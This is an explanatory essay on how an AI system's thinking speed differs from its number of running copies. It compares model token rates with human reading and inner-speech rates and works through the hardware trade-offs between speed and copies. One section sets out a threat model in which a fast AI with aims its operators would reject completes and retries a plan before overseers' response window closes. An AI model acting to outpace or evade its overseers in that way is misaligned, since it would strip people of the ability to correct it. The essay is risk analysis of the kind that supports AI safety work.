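# Running AI Faster Versus Running More of It: Thinking Speed as a Separate Source of Danger

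## Speed and number of copies are two different quantities

An AI system's speed is how quickly it gets through a piece of thinking. Writers on AI risk worried about speed long before there was much to measure. A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, which its developer can load onto computer chips and run many times at once. With a fixed stock of chips, the developer can run many sessions slowly or fewer sessions fast. The chips may do the same amount of work in a day either way, but faster sessions finish a long piece of reasoning sooner, so an AI system can get further before the people around it catch up.

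### The terms

A *copy* (or instance) is one running session of a model, working on its own stream of text and actions. Two copies of a model start out identical, but neither can see the other's work unless somebody passes messages between them. A copy reads and writes text in *tokens*, each about three quarters of an English word. It usually writes them one at a time, because each new token depends on all the tokens before it. *Serial speed* is the rate at which one copy takes steps that must come one after another, measured in tokens per second. *Throughput* is the combined output of all copies, also in tokens per second. A thousand copies at 100 tokens per second and fifty copies at 2,000 both have a throughput of 100,000, but each of the fifty faster copies finishes a long answer twenty times sooner.

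A copy's *speed multiple* is its serial speed divided by a human rate, so it is meaningful only when the human rate is specified. A copy that writes 100 tokens per second produces about 4,500 words a minute, which is 30 times as fast as a person speaking 150 words a minute and 90 times as fast as a person typing 50. Neither human rate measures how fast the person thinks, which is much harder to count.

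*Clock time* is time as people experience it. *Human-equivalent time* is how long a person would need to do the thinking that an AI does in a given stretch of clock time. At a speed multiple of 100, a 48-hour weekend contains 4,800 hours of human-equivalent time, which is more than two years of full-time work. A hundred copies at human speed would also do 4,800 hours of thinking between them that weekend, but each would do only 48 hours, and no line of reasoning could be longer than that unless the copies handed work on to one another.

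### A chain and a search

Suppose a job consists of 1,000 steps, each of which would take a person an hour and needs the result of the step before. If a developer gives the job to 100 copies running at human speed, only one copy can work at a time while the other 99 wait, so the job takes 1,000 hours, or about six weeks running day and night. If the developer instead gives it to one copy running at 100 times human speed, each step takes 36 seconds and the whole job takes 10 hours.

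Now suppose the job is to read 1,000 unrelated files, each of which takes a slow copy an hour. The 100 slow copies read ten files each and finish in 10 hours. The one fast copy reads the files one after another at 36 seconds each and also finishes in 10 hours.

If N is the number of copies, s their speed multiple and t the clock time, the copies can do N × s × t human-equivalent hours of work. A chain of dependent steps that would take one person D hours takes D / s hours of clock time, regardless of N. Most real jobs include both work that can be split among copies and steps that must be done in order. A job with W hours of work, whose longest chain is D hours, takes at least the larger of W / (N × s) and D / s. Suppose a job has 1,000 hours of work and a longest chain of 50 hours. A hundred copies at human speed need at least 50 hours, because of the chain. One copy at 100 times human speed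 needs 10. Ten copies at ten times human speed also need only 10, so past a certain point, trading copies for more speed gains nothing on this job.

This arithmetic is idealized in two ways. It assumes that a developer can trade a hundred slow copies for one exactly a hundred times as fast, and it leaves out the parallelization penalty, the loss from splitting work among more workers.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, defined time for economic purposes as the ability of events to happen one after another, and suggested "serial causal depth" as a better name for it. For example, nobody could have invented the transistor until somebody else had discovered electricity. Computers can fit a great many sequential events into a short time. If people had talked without pause for 150,000 years, making one statement every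 five seconds, the conversation would be about 10^12 statements long. A single processor in 2013 could run about 10^14 events in sequence in a day, though Yudkowsky grants that one multiplication is a much smaller event than one statement.

He also points to an asymmetry familiar to programmers. A fast processor can imitate many slow ones by taking their tasks in turn, which is why the fast copy did as well on the files, but many slow processors cannot always imitate a fast one. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading-group guide, concludes that a comparable fast mind can do at least as well as a group at anything the group can do. It raises one counterexample, that groups bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, but partly withdraws it because one fast system could take up different approaches at different times. That reply holds only to the extent that the system can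 vary its approach. But a hundred copies of one model are hardly a diverse group either, which further weakens the counterexample for AI.

The same guide gives the everyday example of trying to find a fact on the internet quickly. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people working side by side find it only a little sooner than one would. This is probably because the task, though it seems easy to divide, is mostly a short series of steps that each depend on the one before, such as entering a query, glancing at the results and writing a better query.

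### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes speed from numbers in *Superintelligence* (2014). Its third chapter describes three ways a mind could far exceed a human one. A *speed superintelligence* can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* is a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of anything that exists now across many general fields. It does best on problems that can be split into parts. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and much cleverer, so it can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, roughly as people can do tasks that other animals cannot.

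Bostrom's simplest example of the first form is a whole brain emulation, a working software model of a particular human brain, on fast hardware. According to the passage that Milan reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds*, an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. That is about right, since eight hours multiplied by a million is a little over 900 years of continuous work. Bostrom then describes a friend dropping a teacup in front of a mind running 10,000 times faster than a human's. The cup drifts towards the carpet "over the course of several hours", long enough to order another, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. In fact, a cup that falls one metre is in the air for 0.45 seconds, which such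 a mind would experience as about an hour and a quarter.

The emulation in these examples has the same abilities as the person it came from and differs only in speed, so it is the clearest case of speed as a separate quantity. The case is artificial, though, because nobody has built such an emulation and today's AI systems are not copies of people.

Bostrom lists speed and copying as separate advantages of digital minds in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, an excerpt published by AI Impacts. On speed, he compares neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with processors that run at about two billion cycles a second. The brain compensates by using many neurons in parallel, but anything it does in under a second can involve little more than a hundred sequential operations, and many useful algorithms can't be divided up that way. On copying, he notes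 that software can be duplicated faithfully to fill the available hardware, and that a billion copies of a program could synchronise their databases so that each had whatever any of them learned in the past hour. Humans can't do this, which makes a group of AI copies a better team than a group of humans. But a step that depends on an earlier one still has to wait for it to finish, however many copies there are.

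Bostrom distinguishes what a mind can do directly from what it can do by first building something else, and holds that all three forms can do the same things indirectly. For example, a fast mind of ordinary ability could spend its extra centuries designing a cleverer one. So if speed is a danger in its own right, that is easiest to see over short stretches of clock time, before a fast mind has had time to produce one of the other forms.

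### The danger claim, and who has pressed it

At its strongest, the claim is that an AI no cleverer than a person could still act before people can respond. Suppose an AI has the abilities of a competent professional, an aim its operators would reject if they knew of it, and a plan that would take a person 200 hours of consecutive thought. The person would need five working weeks, and would meet colleagues and leave traces during that time. At 100 times human speed, the AI would need two hours. If its first attempt failed, it could work out several more between Friday evening and Monday morning.

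People can stop a sped-up AI only within the *response window*, the clock time between the first detectable sign of trouble and the point when correction no longer works. If that window closes before anyone reads the alert, they can't stop the AI, even if they would have seen through its plan given a week. A hundred slow copies might do damage in a hundred places, but someone watching one of them could at least follow what it was doing.

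The claim depends on whether the AI can take the harmful steps at its own pace, since an AI that needs a parcel delivered must wait as long as anyone else. It also depends on how quickly people respond, and organisations are usually slower than the people in them. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a shop employee who can stop a thief within seconds. The shop's intelligence went into designing the procedures and incentives that put the employee by the door, which may have taken months or years. An institution can react quickly to what it has prepared for, but it has to think through anything else before it can react. Yudkowsky raised the resulting policy question in 2013: at what stage would events set off by an AI move too fast for governments, which react in weeks or months, and then for individuals, who react in minutes or seconds?

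Writers who warn about the danger of AI speed make different claims. Bostrom treats speed as one of several routes to superintelligence. Yudkowsky thinks extra speed is worth more than extra minds, and better thinking is worth more than either. In 2013 he doubted that faster hardware would be a key continuing factor in an AI's self-improvement, but he expected very fast thinking to arrive eventually, and it has stayed prominent in his public warnings. In his March 2023 TIME essay, he asked readers to picture an alien civilization "thinking at millions of times human speeds". *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book he wrote with Nate Soares, gives a more cautious number. Transistors switch billions of times a second and neurons fire about a hundred times a second, a ratio of at least ten million. Allowing a thousand consecutive switches for each firing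 reduces the ratio to 10,000. This figure estimates what physics permits on existing hardware and is little guide to how fast any actual AI system runs. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, keeps the full ten million in *slow motion videos as ai risk intuition pumps*, which uses slowed-down footage of people to illustrate how humans would look to a machine that fast.

The essayist Gwern Branwen comes closest to stating the claim plainly. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* (2025), Branwen argues that AI systems may end up much faster than people even if they never become much more intelligent, because no law of nature limits a human-level AI to the speed of human thought. Branwen starts with a demonstration on Cerebras chips, in which a language model with 70 billion parameters wrote 1,500 tokens per second and finished a programming task in about a second and a half. To cut that time, engineers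 could prune the model and train a smaller one to reproduce its results, shorten the reasoning it writes out before answering, design terser programming languages for it, or etch its weights permanently into a chip and run the chip hot. Branwen would not be surprised if these changes together cut the task to 10 milliseconds, which is 150 times faster and about the time a virtual-reality headset has to redraw its picture.

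Nobody has built that machine, and the 10 milliseconds is an informed guess about improvements that may not combine so neatly. Some of them would probably also make the model less capable, since a model compressed to use fewer operations tends to lose some skill. Branwen's remedy is to run ten copies in parallel and keep the best answer. Several of the improvements don't change tokens per second but reduce the number of tokens the task needs, so a copy can finish a task much sooner at the same serial speed.

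Branwen doubts that anyone will need complicated programs written in milliseconds. The argument about danger instead draws on control theory, in which a controller's speed, precision and intelligence can partly substitute for one another. Even a small lead in speed over an opponent may give a disproportionately large advantage. A trading firm that is a nanosecond ahead may take most of the profitable trades. A robot hand with a high-speed camera needs almost no intelligence to win every round of rock-paper-scissors, because it can detect which shape the human hand is starting to make.

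## How fast AI systems run compared with human thought

Psychologists have measured how fast people read, talk and silently form sentences. Any of these rates can be the human baseline for calculating how many times faster an AI system runs.

### Reading, talking and inner speech

Reading speed is the best-measured speed of human thought. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. They read fiction slightly faster, at 260, because its words are shorter, and they read aloud at 183. Psychologists had long given 300 as the normal silent rate, but much of the early evidence came from university students reading short, easy passages.

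A person reading at 238 words a minute is following an argument that somebody else has composed, and coming up with the argument usually takes much longer. Reading speed still measures something about thinking, because the limit seems to lie in understanding language more than in moving the eyes. According to *A Lingering Question Addressed*, people can follow speech well at up to about 275 words a minute, and they listen most efficiently at close to their reading speed.

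People talk more slowly than they read. Brysbaert and Vantieghem (2023), in *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate*, timed 94 Dutch speakers on several tasks. On average, the participants read silently at 252 words a minute and talked about their daily routine and the pandemic at 176 and 180 words a minute, respectively. They reached 327 words a minute when counting from one to ten as fast as they could, so people can speak faster than they ordinarily do. Individual silent reading speeds ranged from 129 to 878 words a minute.

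Inner speech, or talking silently to oneself, is closer to what most people mean by thinking, but nobody can time it from outside. People often talk to themselves in clipped phrases that stand for full sentences. The thought "keys, car, late" might take fifteen words to write out. R. J. Korba estimated that this clipped speech runs at about 380 words a minute, and that the same thoughts written out in full would come to about 4,200 words for each minute of thinking.

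The figure of 4,200 words a minute comes from converting clipped inner speech into full sentences, so it depends on how many words someone uses to spell out each fragment. People don't silently recite full sentences that fast. In *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions*, Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel (2016) asked 20 adults to make up sentences, some aloud and some silently, and to time themselves. The silent sentences were only slightly faster, a difference the researchers attribute to the time it takes to move the tongue and lips. When people think in full sentences, they do so at roughly talking speed.

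Words per minute is a poor measure of thinking speed for people who do much of their thinking without words. Nedergaard and Lupyan report that inner speech ranges from nearly constant in some adults to absent in others. Adults with little inner speech did worse at remembering words and judging rhymes, but switched between tasks just as well as those with a lot.

Forecasters have still needed a number for the speed of human thought, and some use Korba's 380 words a minute. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, uses 10 words a second, or 600 a minute.

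### The estimate of 10 bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, compare very different activities by measuring information instead of words. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In Twenty Questions, a player thinks of something within a few seconds, and a good guesser finds it with twenty such questions. The player must have picked from about a million possibilities (2^20), which is 20 bits in a few seconds, or at most about 10 bits per second.

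Typing gives a similar result. An advanced typist writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. To exclude the limit of finger speed, Zheng and Meister turn to people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. One record holder inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. A cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, at about 12 bits per second. Their other estimates range from about 5 bits per second for memorising strings of binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, so 10 bits per second is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and the rate varies with the task.

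The number measures the output of thinking. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains it as how much uncertainty about a task's result a person removes each second. Which key a typist presses counts as information because it changes the text, but how hard they press it does not. By this measure, a chess player who thinks for ten minutes and then picks one of 30 legal moves has produced about 5 bits in 600 seconds. That is less than a thousandth of the typist's rate, but it doesn't mean the chess player was thinking a thousand times more slowly. Similarly, an AI model that writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning and then chooses among four answers has produced only two bits.

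The estimate also leaves out what the brain does without conscious attention. The New York Times (2024) quotes the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei, who thinks counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate. He finds the argument convincing for conscious tasks and memories, though.

If each character again carries one bit, a model writing 750 tokens per second produces about 2,800 bits per second, or 280 times the human figure. This is the same comparison as the one with a fast typist, only in different units, so measuring in bits still requires choosing a human baseline.

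### How fast current models write

In early April 2023, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, wrote about 370 words a minute (about 8 tokens per second) through the company's developer interface. This is almost exactly Korba's rate for clipped inner speech. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, wrote about 1,200 words a minute.

Frontier models on ordinary service now write several times faster than GPT-4 did. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, measured GPT-6 Astra at 45 tokens per second on its "max" setting, which uses the most reasoning, and at 47 on the next setting down. Another of its pages, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 39. The company measured Claude Fable 5.1 at up to 69. These figures include the wait before the first token, so the models write somewhat faster once they start.

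Customers can also pay for more speed. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 normally writes 52.8 tokens per second and about 2.5 times as many in its fast mode, or roughly 130. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* offers the same speed-up at twice the normal price per token.

The largest jump came in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service on Cerebras chips that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times its standard speed. That implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second. OpenAI grants that speeds like this had usually required a smaller or more specialised model. In February, for example, *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark wrote more than 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras chips. GPT-5.6 Sol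 was OpenAI's most intelligent model when it joined Ultrafast, though only a select group of customers could use it at that speed.

The top speed of an OpenAI flagship model rose about ninetyfold in a little over three years, from GPT-4 in April 2023 to Ultrafast. The speed of ordinary service rose only five- or sixfold. Most of the difference comes from specialised chips, so an AI developer may be able to run its models internally at far higher speeds than most of its customers get.

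### Speed multiples against different human rates

Each multiple below is a model's rate in words per minute divided by a human rate, at 1.33 tokens to the word.

| Human rate (words a minute) | GPT-4, April 2023 (8 tokens/s) | GPT-6 Astra, ordinary service (45 tokens/s) | Claude Fable 5.1, ordinary service (69 tokens/s) | GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast (750 tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast typing (120) | 3.1 | 17 | 26 | 282 |
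| Talking (180) | 2.1 | 11 | 17 | 188 |
| Silent reading (238) | 1.6 | 8.5 | 13 | 142 |
| Clipped inner speech (380) | 1.0 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 89 |
| *AI 2027* (600) | 0.6 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 56 |
| Inner speech written out in full (4,200) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 8 |

The choice of human rate can make AI sound fast or slow, because it changes the comparison by a factor of 35. Ultrafast is 282 times as fast as a fast typist but only 8 times as fast as Korba's written-out inner speech. On the inner-speech baseline, GPT-6 Astra on ordinary service is slower than human thought.

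The right baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. Typing or talking speed is best for estimating how long a person would need to produce the same text, though it gives a minimum because most people also have to stop and think. Silent reading speed is better for judging whether a person can keep up with what an AI is doing. A person needs about eight and a half minutes to read one minute of output from GPT-6 Astra on ordinary service, and two hours and 22 minutes to read one minute of Ultrafast output. These times don't include checking whether the output is right.

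The rates from 380 to 4,200 words a minute give a more accurate comparison of AI and human thinking speed, but they have the weakest evidence.

### Why clock rates do not measure thinking speed

Transistors switch ten million times as fast as neurons fire, a ratio far larger than any multiple in the table. Both rates are real, but one tick of a processor's clock does very little of the work of writing a word.

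The essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* describes delays on the A100, an Nvidia chip that many AI developers have used. Its clock ticks about 1.4 billion times a second. Reading from the nearest memory on the chip takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. A language model works mainly by multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. Even the smallest matrix multiplication takes the chip at least 4.5 microseconds, and the chip runs efficiently only when each multiplication is large enough to take about 100 microseconds.

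A typical large model has about 100 layers, each of which needs at least two multiplications, one after the other. At 100 microseconds per multiplication, each token takes at least 20 milliseconds, which limits one copy to about 50 tokens per second. The chip can run many copies during those 20 milliseconds, but it can't produce any copy's next token sooner.

On these figures, the chip's clock ticks about 28 million times for each token, or 37 million times for each word. A person reading at 238 words a minute spends about a quarter of a second on each word, long enough for a neuron firing a hundred times a second to fire about 25 times. The chip's clock ticks about 14 million times as fast as the neuron fires, but the chip needs about 1.5 million times as many ticks per word as the neuron has firings, so it is only about nine times as fast as the reader.

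Some hardware can exceed that 50 tokens per second. Ultrafast runs a frontier model 15 times faster, at 750 tokens per second, on chips that hold the model's weights close to where the calculations happen. Even the A100 could in theory exceed 1,000 tokens per second if every multiplication took the minimum 4.5 microseconds, though the chip would then do very little work for its cost. The argument against using clock rates still holds, because even at 750 tokens per second, a chip with a billion ticks a second would use more than a million of them on each token.

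The essay goes further and argues that current models do not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. A common estimate of the brain's computing power is 10^15 operations per second, and a large model needs 10^11 to 10^12 operations per token. So the brain has enough raw capacity to run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. But no person can use that capacity to read or write 1,000 tokens per second, and someone trying to follow an AI's work still reads at 238 words a minute.

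Some replies defend the large numbers as estimates of what engineers could build. One reply imagines a machine with a separate multiplying circuit for every weight in a model. For a model with 175 billion weights, that would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100, Nvidia's successor to the A100. The reply estimates that this machine could run about a million times faster than the brain. The essay's author objected that, even at the speed of light, signals would take too long to cross so large a chip. The reply proposed using thousands of smaller chips with optical links between them, but conceded that nobody would have much use for the speed, since cameras and robots could not keep up. The estimates in the millions therefore apply to a hypothetical, very expensive machine and not to any system now running.

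The large numbers may be attractive partly because they are true of some tasks. A computer multiplies whole numbers more than ten billion times faster than a person does. By the essay's rough count, a model writing 50 tokens per second is about 20 times faster than a person typing. The computers in both cases may have the same clock rate, but producing a token takes far more calculation than multiplying two numbers.

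### What a token comparison leaves out

Tokens per second are a much better guide to thinking speed than clock rates, but the amount of thought per token varies. A model may write thousands of words of reasoning to reach a conclusion that an expert sees at a glance. It may also write code as quickly as small talk, while people write code much more slowly than they chat. The multiples in the table can therefore overstate or understate AI's speed advantage, depending on the task.

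How long an AI system takes to finish a task depends on how many tokens it writes as well as how fast it writes them. In Artificial Analysis's figures, GPT-6 Astra writes at nearly the same speed at its two highest settings (45 and 47 tokens per second), but it takes 19.2 minutes per task at the higher setting and 9.4 at the lower. Multiplying speed by time gives about 52,000 tokens per task at the higher setting and 26,500 at the lower. The extra reasoning raises the model's score on the company's intelligence index from 55 to 57.

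Those 52,000 tokens are about 39,000 words, which a person would need almost three hours to read. They count as three hours of human-equivalent time only if a person doing the task would also have to work through about 39,000 words, and for most tasks people don't. Estimates of human-equivalent time based on token counts are therefore likely to be too high for a model that writes at length.

AI models can read much faster than they write. A model has to write its tokens in order, but it can process the text it receives in parallel because that text already exists. Artificial Analysis recorded GPT-6 Astra reading 1.68 billion tokens and writing 54.3 million across all the tests behind its index, or about 31 read for every one written. At 39 tokens written per second, that averages about 1,200 tokens read per second, roughly 230 times human reading speed. The same model writes only about seven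 times as fast as a person reads. Much of the 1.68 billion was probably repeated text, because an AI agent commonly receives the record of its earlier steps again at each new step, so 230 is best treated as an upper estimate. Even so, a model searching long documents for one line has a much greater advantage over a person than its writing speed suggests.

A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so if an AI system runs all week, its speed multiple over that employee grows by a factor of 4.2. Compared with someone who reads for a living, Ultrafast's multiple rises from 142 to about 600. An AI system benefits from the extra hours only if it has enough to do at night and at weekends without waiting for a person to answer a question or approve a step.

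### Clock times for whole tasks

Timing complete tasks avoids having to decide how much thought a token represents. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports tests by Cerebras, which makes the chips that Ultrafast runs on. One test used Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that usually only people with a doctorate in the subject can answer. GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast finished in 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes to reach comparable accuracy. Sol was therefore seven times as fast as Fable 5 on the whole test, although it writes tokens eleven times as fast.

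If Cerebras ran the questions one at a time, Sol spent about 16 seconds on each. In that time, a person reading 238 words a minute would get through about 64 words and might not finish reading the question.

The gap between token speed and task speed was wider on GDPval, a benchmark of professional knowledge work. Er reports that Ultrafast completed tasks 5.6 times as fast as the same model on ordinary service, although its advertised token speed-up was as much as 14 times. The remaining time probably went on steps that running the model on faster chips does not shorten, such as running other software.

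A newer model can also finish tasks sooner while writing more slowly, so tokens per second alone can be a misleading measure of speed. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well AI systems operate a computer, OpenAI used simulated delays to estimate that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75. Astra also scored higher, with 72.6% compared with Sol's 65.7%. On ordinary service, however, Astra writes 39 to 47 tokens per second, while Sol writes about 54. If those speeds applied in the test, Astra must have saved time by using fewer tokens or fewer steps.

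Using a smaller model with less reasoning shortens the time much further. Artificial Analysis's November 2026 *Comparison of Models* lists 0.6 minutes per task for GPT-6 Luna on its low setting, about a thirtieth of GPT-6 Astra's time on its highest setting. Luna is also weaker, so the comparison only matters for tasks that both models can do.

All of these tests compare AI systems with one another. The time horizons that the evaluator METR publishes do not compare AI speed with human speed either, because they record how long a task takes a skilled person but not how long the AI took. A model that succeeds at tasks that take a person eight hours might finish one in ten minutes or in ten hours.

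An AI that can do a task does not necessarily do it much faster than a person. In the replies to *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, its author gives chess as a counterexample to a commenter's claim that AIs have so far always been much faster at the tasks they can do. In 1997 the supercomputer Deep Blue played at about the level of Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. For a while, chess programs on ordinary computers could also play at the level of the best humans, but only with vastly more time to think than the humans had.

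Models that reason at length can also be slower than a person on short tasks. GPT-6 Astra takes 19.2 minutes per task at its highest setting, counting only the time it spends generating text. At that pace, it would be about six times as fast as a professional on a task that takes the professional two hours. On a question the professional could answer in five minutes, it would take nearly four times as long, even though it writes eight and a half times as fast as the professional can read.

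## What a faster copy costs in number of copies

A developer can make each copy of an AI run faster without buying more chips by running fewer copies on the chips it already has. How many copies it must give up depends on how a chip produces a token, especially how long the chip takes to fetch data from memory.

### How a model writes a token

When a model answers a request, it first processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, then writes its answer one token at a time. For each step, the model turns the newest token into a list of several thousand numbers. The chip fetches the first layer's weights from memory, multiplies the list by them and passes the result to the second layer, and so on to the last. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token and adds it to the text, and only then can the chip start again at the first layer.

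The layers also need the earlier text. Reprocessing it all at every step would be slow, so the chip stores some intermediate results for each earlier token and reads them back. Each copy has its own stored context, which grows as the copy writes. The weights are the same for all copies, so the chip can fetch them once and use them for a *batch* of copies that each need a next token.

Batching matters because chips calculate much faster than they fetch data. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, gives an example in *How fast can we perform a forward pass* (2022). Suppose an A100 chip has to multiply one copy's numbers by 16 matrices, each 4,096 numbers wide and high. Fetching the matrices takes 330 microseconds and the calculation takes 1.6. If the chip serves 256 copies at once, fetching takes 350 microseconds and calculating takes 400. The chip can do both at the same time, so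 all 256 copies are finished in 400 microseconds, compared with 330 for a single copy. Running one copy instead of 256 would make that copy about a fifth faster but lose more than 99% of the chip's output.

When fetching is the limit, a copy's serial speed is approximately:

tokens per second per copy = memory bandwidth ÷ (bytes of weights + batch size × bytes of context per copy)

*Memory bandwidth* is the number of bytes the hardware can fetch per second. In an example from *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a phone fetches 77 gigabytes per second and runs a small model with 4 gigabytes of weights. If we ignore context, the model can write at most 19 tokens per second.

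As long as the model's weights are much larger than all the copies' contexts combined, adding a copy to the batch hardly slows the others, so large batches are good for running many copies. Once contexts make up most of the data being fetched, each added copy noticeably slows the rest. A developer who wants speed therefore keeps the batch small and spreads the weights over many chips, which fetch their shares at the same time.

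Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) applies this reasoning to Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia GPUs (the most common type of AI chip). The weights take up 500 gigabytes and the rack fetches 576,000 gigabytes per second, so reading them all takes about 0.87 milliseconds. Each copy with about 8,500 tokens of context adds only half a microsecond. On these ideal figures, one copy alone would write about 1,150 tokens per second, while 870 copies would write about 770 each. Going from one copy to 870 slows each copy by a third but multiplies total output by almost 600.

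Beyond 870 copies, computing speed limits the rack's throughput, partly because the rack also has to read new prompts. Adding more copies slows the existing ones without raising throughput. With 25,000 tokens of context, the rack reaches that point at 130 copies. *SLIM* (2026) found the same pattern in tests of four small models. Throughput rose almost in proportion to batch size and then levelled off, while the delay kept growing.

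### The same thousand chips, slow or fast

The clearest calculation of the trade is in *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario. Dean imagines a chip that a leading AI company might design for itself by 2027, with 17.8 terabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 720 terabytes per second. The model has 10 trillion weights, which take up 5 terabytes. Dean sets aside 1.8 terabytes for other purposes, leaving 11 terabytes (11,000 gigabytes) for context. At 25 gigabytes per copy, that is enough for 440 copies on each chip.

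| | Many slow copies | Few fast copies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sharing one set of weights | 1 | 10 |
| Copies in each batch | 440 | 10 |
| Copies on 1,000 chips | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Data fetched for each step | 16 terabytes | 5.3 terabytes |
| Combined bandwidth | 720 terabytes/s | 7,200 terabytes/s |
| Tokens per second per copy | 45 | 1,350 |
| Throughput, tokens per second | 19.8 million | 1.35 million |

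Each copy becomes 30 times faster, but the number of copies falls 440-fold. Total throughput falls about 15-fold because fewer copies share each fetch of the weights. The chips fetch 36 gigabytes for every token they produce in the slow arrangement and about 530 in the fast one. A million-token line of reasoning takes a single copy a little over six hours at 45 tokens per second and about 12 minutes at 1,350.

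By the bandwidth formula alone, the company could reach the same speed and keep far more copies. If 30 chips shared each set of weights and served 440 copies, each copy would run at 1,350 tokens per second, and the thousand chips would hold about 14,700 copies with no loss of throughput. But the formula leaves out the time that chips sharing a model need to exchange results at every layer. Dean limits the fast arrangement to ten chips for that reason, and even then assumes that the links between them cause no delay. So the 440-fold drop in copies, calculated for a chip that nobody has built, comes partly from Dean's choice of arrangement.

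### Steinhardt's rule

Steinhardt derived a general rule that accounts for the exchange of data. For any number k, a developer can replace k³ copies with one copy that runs k² times as fast, so throughput falls by a factor of k.

The rule follows from the geometry of matrix multiplication. The developer cuts each large matrix into square blocks and gives one block to each chip. A chip's share of the work has three dimensions, the two sides of its block and the number of copies in the batch. If these are the dimensions of a box, the amount of calculation is proportional to the box's volume, and the amount of data the chip has to move is proportional to the areas of its faces.

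If the developer halves all three dimensions (k = 2), each chip does an eighth of the calculation and moves a quarter of the data. If moving data is the limit, the step takes a quarter of the time. The model occupies four times as many chips, which together run half as many copies at once. The same stock of chips therefore runs an eighth as many copies, each four times as fast, so total throughput halves.

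By this rule, making copies 30 times faster would cut their number by a factor of 164 and their total throughput by a factor of 5.5. Dean's arrangement is nearly three times as expensive, because it uses a very small batch to save on links between chips.

Steinhardt applied the rule to a forecast of an AI model in 2030. The model normally runs at five times human speed, if humans think at Korba's 380 words a minute. At that speed, 1.8 million copies would each do a year's work in 2.4 months. If k is 5, one copy running 25 times faster replaces every 125 copies. That would leave 14,400 copies at 125 times human speed, each finishing a year's work in three days.

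Steinhardt's own figure for those three days is 360,000 agents, 25 times as many. His figure holds the total amount of computing fixed, while the figure of 14,400 holds the number of chips fixed. According to a footnote to the forecast, the 1.8 million is measured in years of work at human speed. It therefore describes an amount of computing, which a developer could use slowly on a few chips or quickly on many. Each year of work takes five times as much computing at the faster setting, so the same amount of computing produces 360,000 years of work. On the original chips, 14,400 fast copies would need the full 2.4 months to do that work. To finish in three days, the developer would need 25 times as many chips.

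So 14,400 is the right number for a developer with a fixed stock of chips, and even that may be too high. The forecast estimates that the chips used to train the model could run 1.5 million copies at human speed, or 300,000 at five times human speed. The rule would turn those into 2,400 copies at 125 times human speed.

### Where more chips stop helping

Steinhardt's rule can't hold indefinitely, because even the shortest message between two chips takes some time. In *Inference economics of language models*, Erdil (2025) worked out where the rule stops holding. Spreading a model over more chips reduces the time each chip spends fetching weights, but it also lengthens the exchanges between chips, because more of them have to take part in each one. Past a certain number, adding chips lengthens the exchanges by more than it shortens the fetching, so the copy slows down no matter how much the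 developer is willing to pay.

In a simple version of Erdil's model, GPT-3, an older OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, runs fastest on 42 Nvidia H100 chips, at 148 tokens per second. By Erdil's formula, each token then takes about 2.5 milliseconds of fetching and 4.2 milliseconds of exchanging results. With 84 chips, the speed would fall to about 133 tokens per second. If published reports of GPT-4's design are right, its top speed is 56 tokens per second, on 173 chips.

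Erdil also found that the top speed of ordinary models falls roughly with the square root of their size. In Google's tests, models with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights needed at least 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. A developer can therefore also give up some capability for speed, since a model a quarter of the size can run about twice as fast.

The limit of 50 tokens per second in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* has a different basis. It assumes that every multiplication is large enough to keep an A100 busy. This makes it a limit on running fast and cheaply at once, and engineers have found several ways around it.

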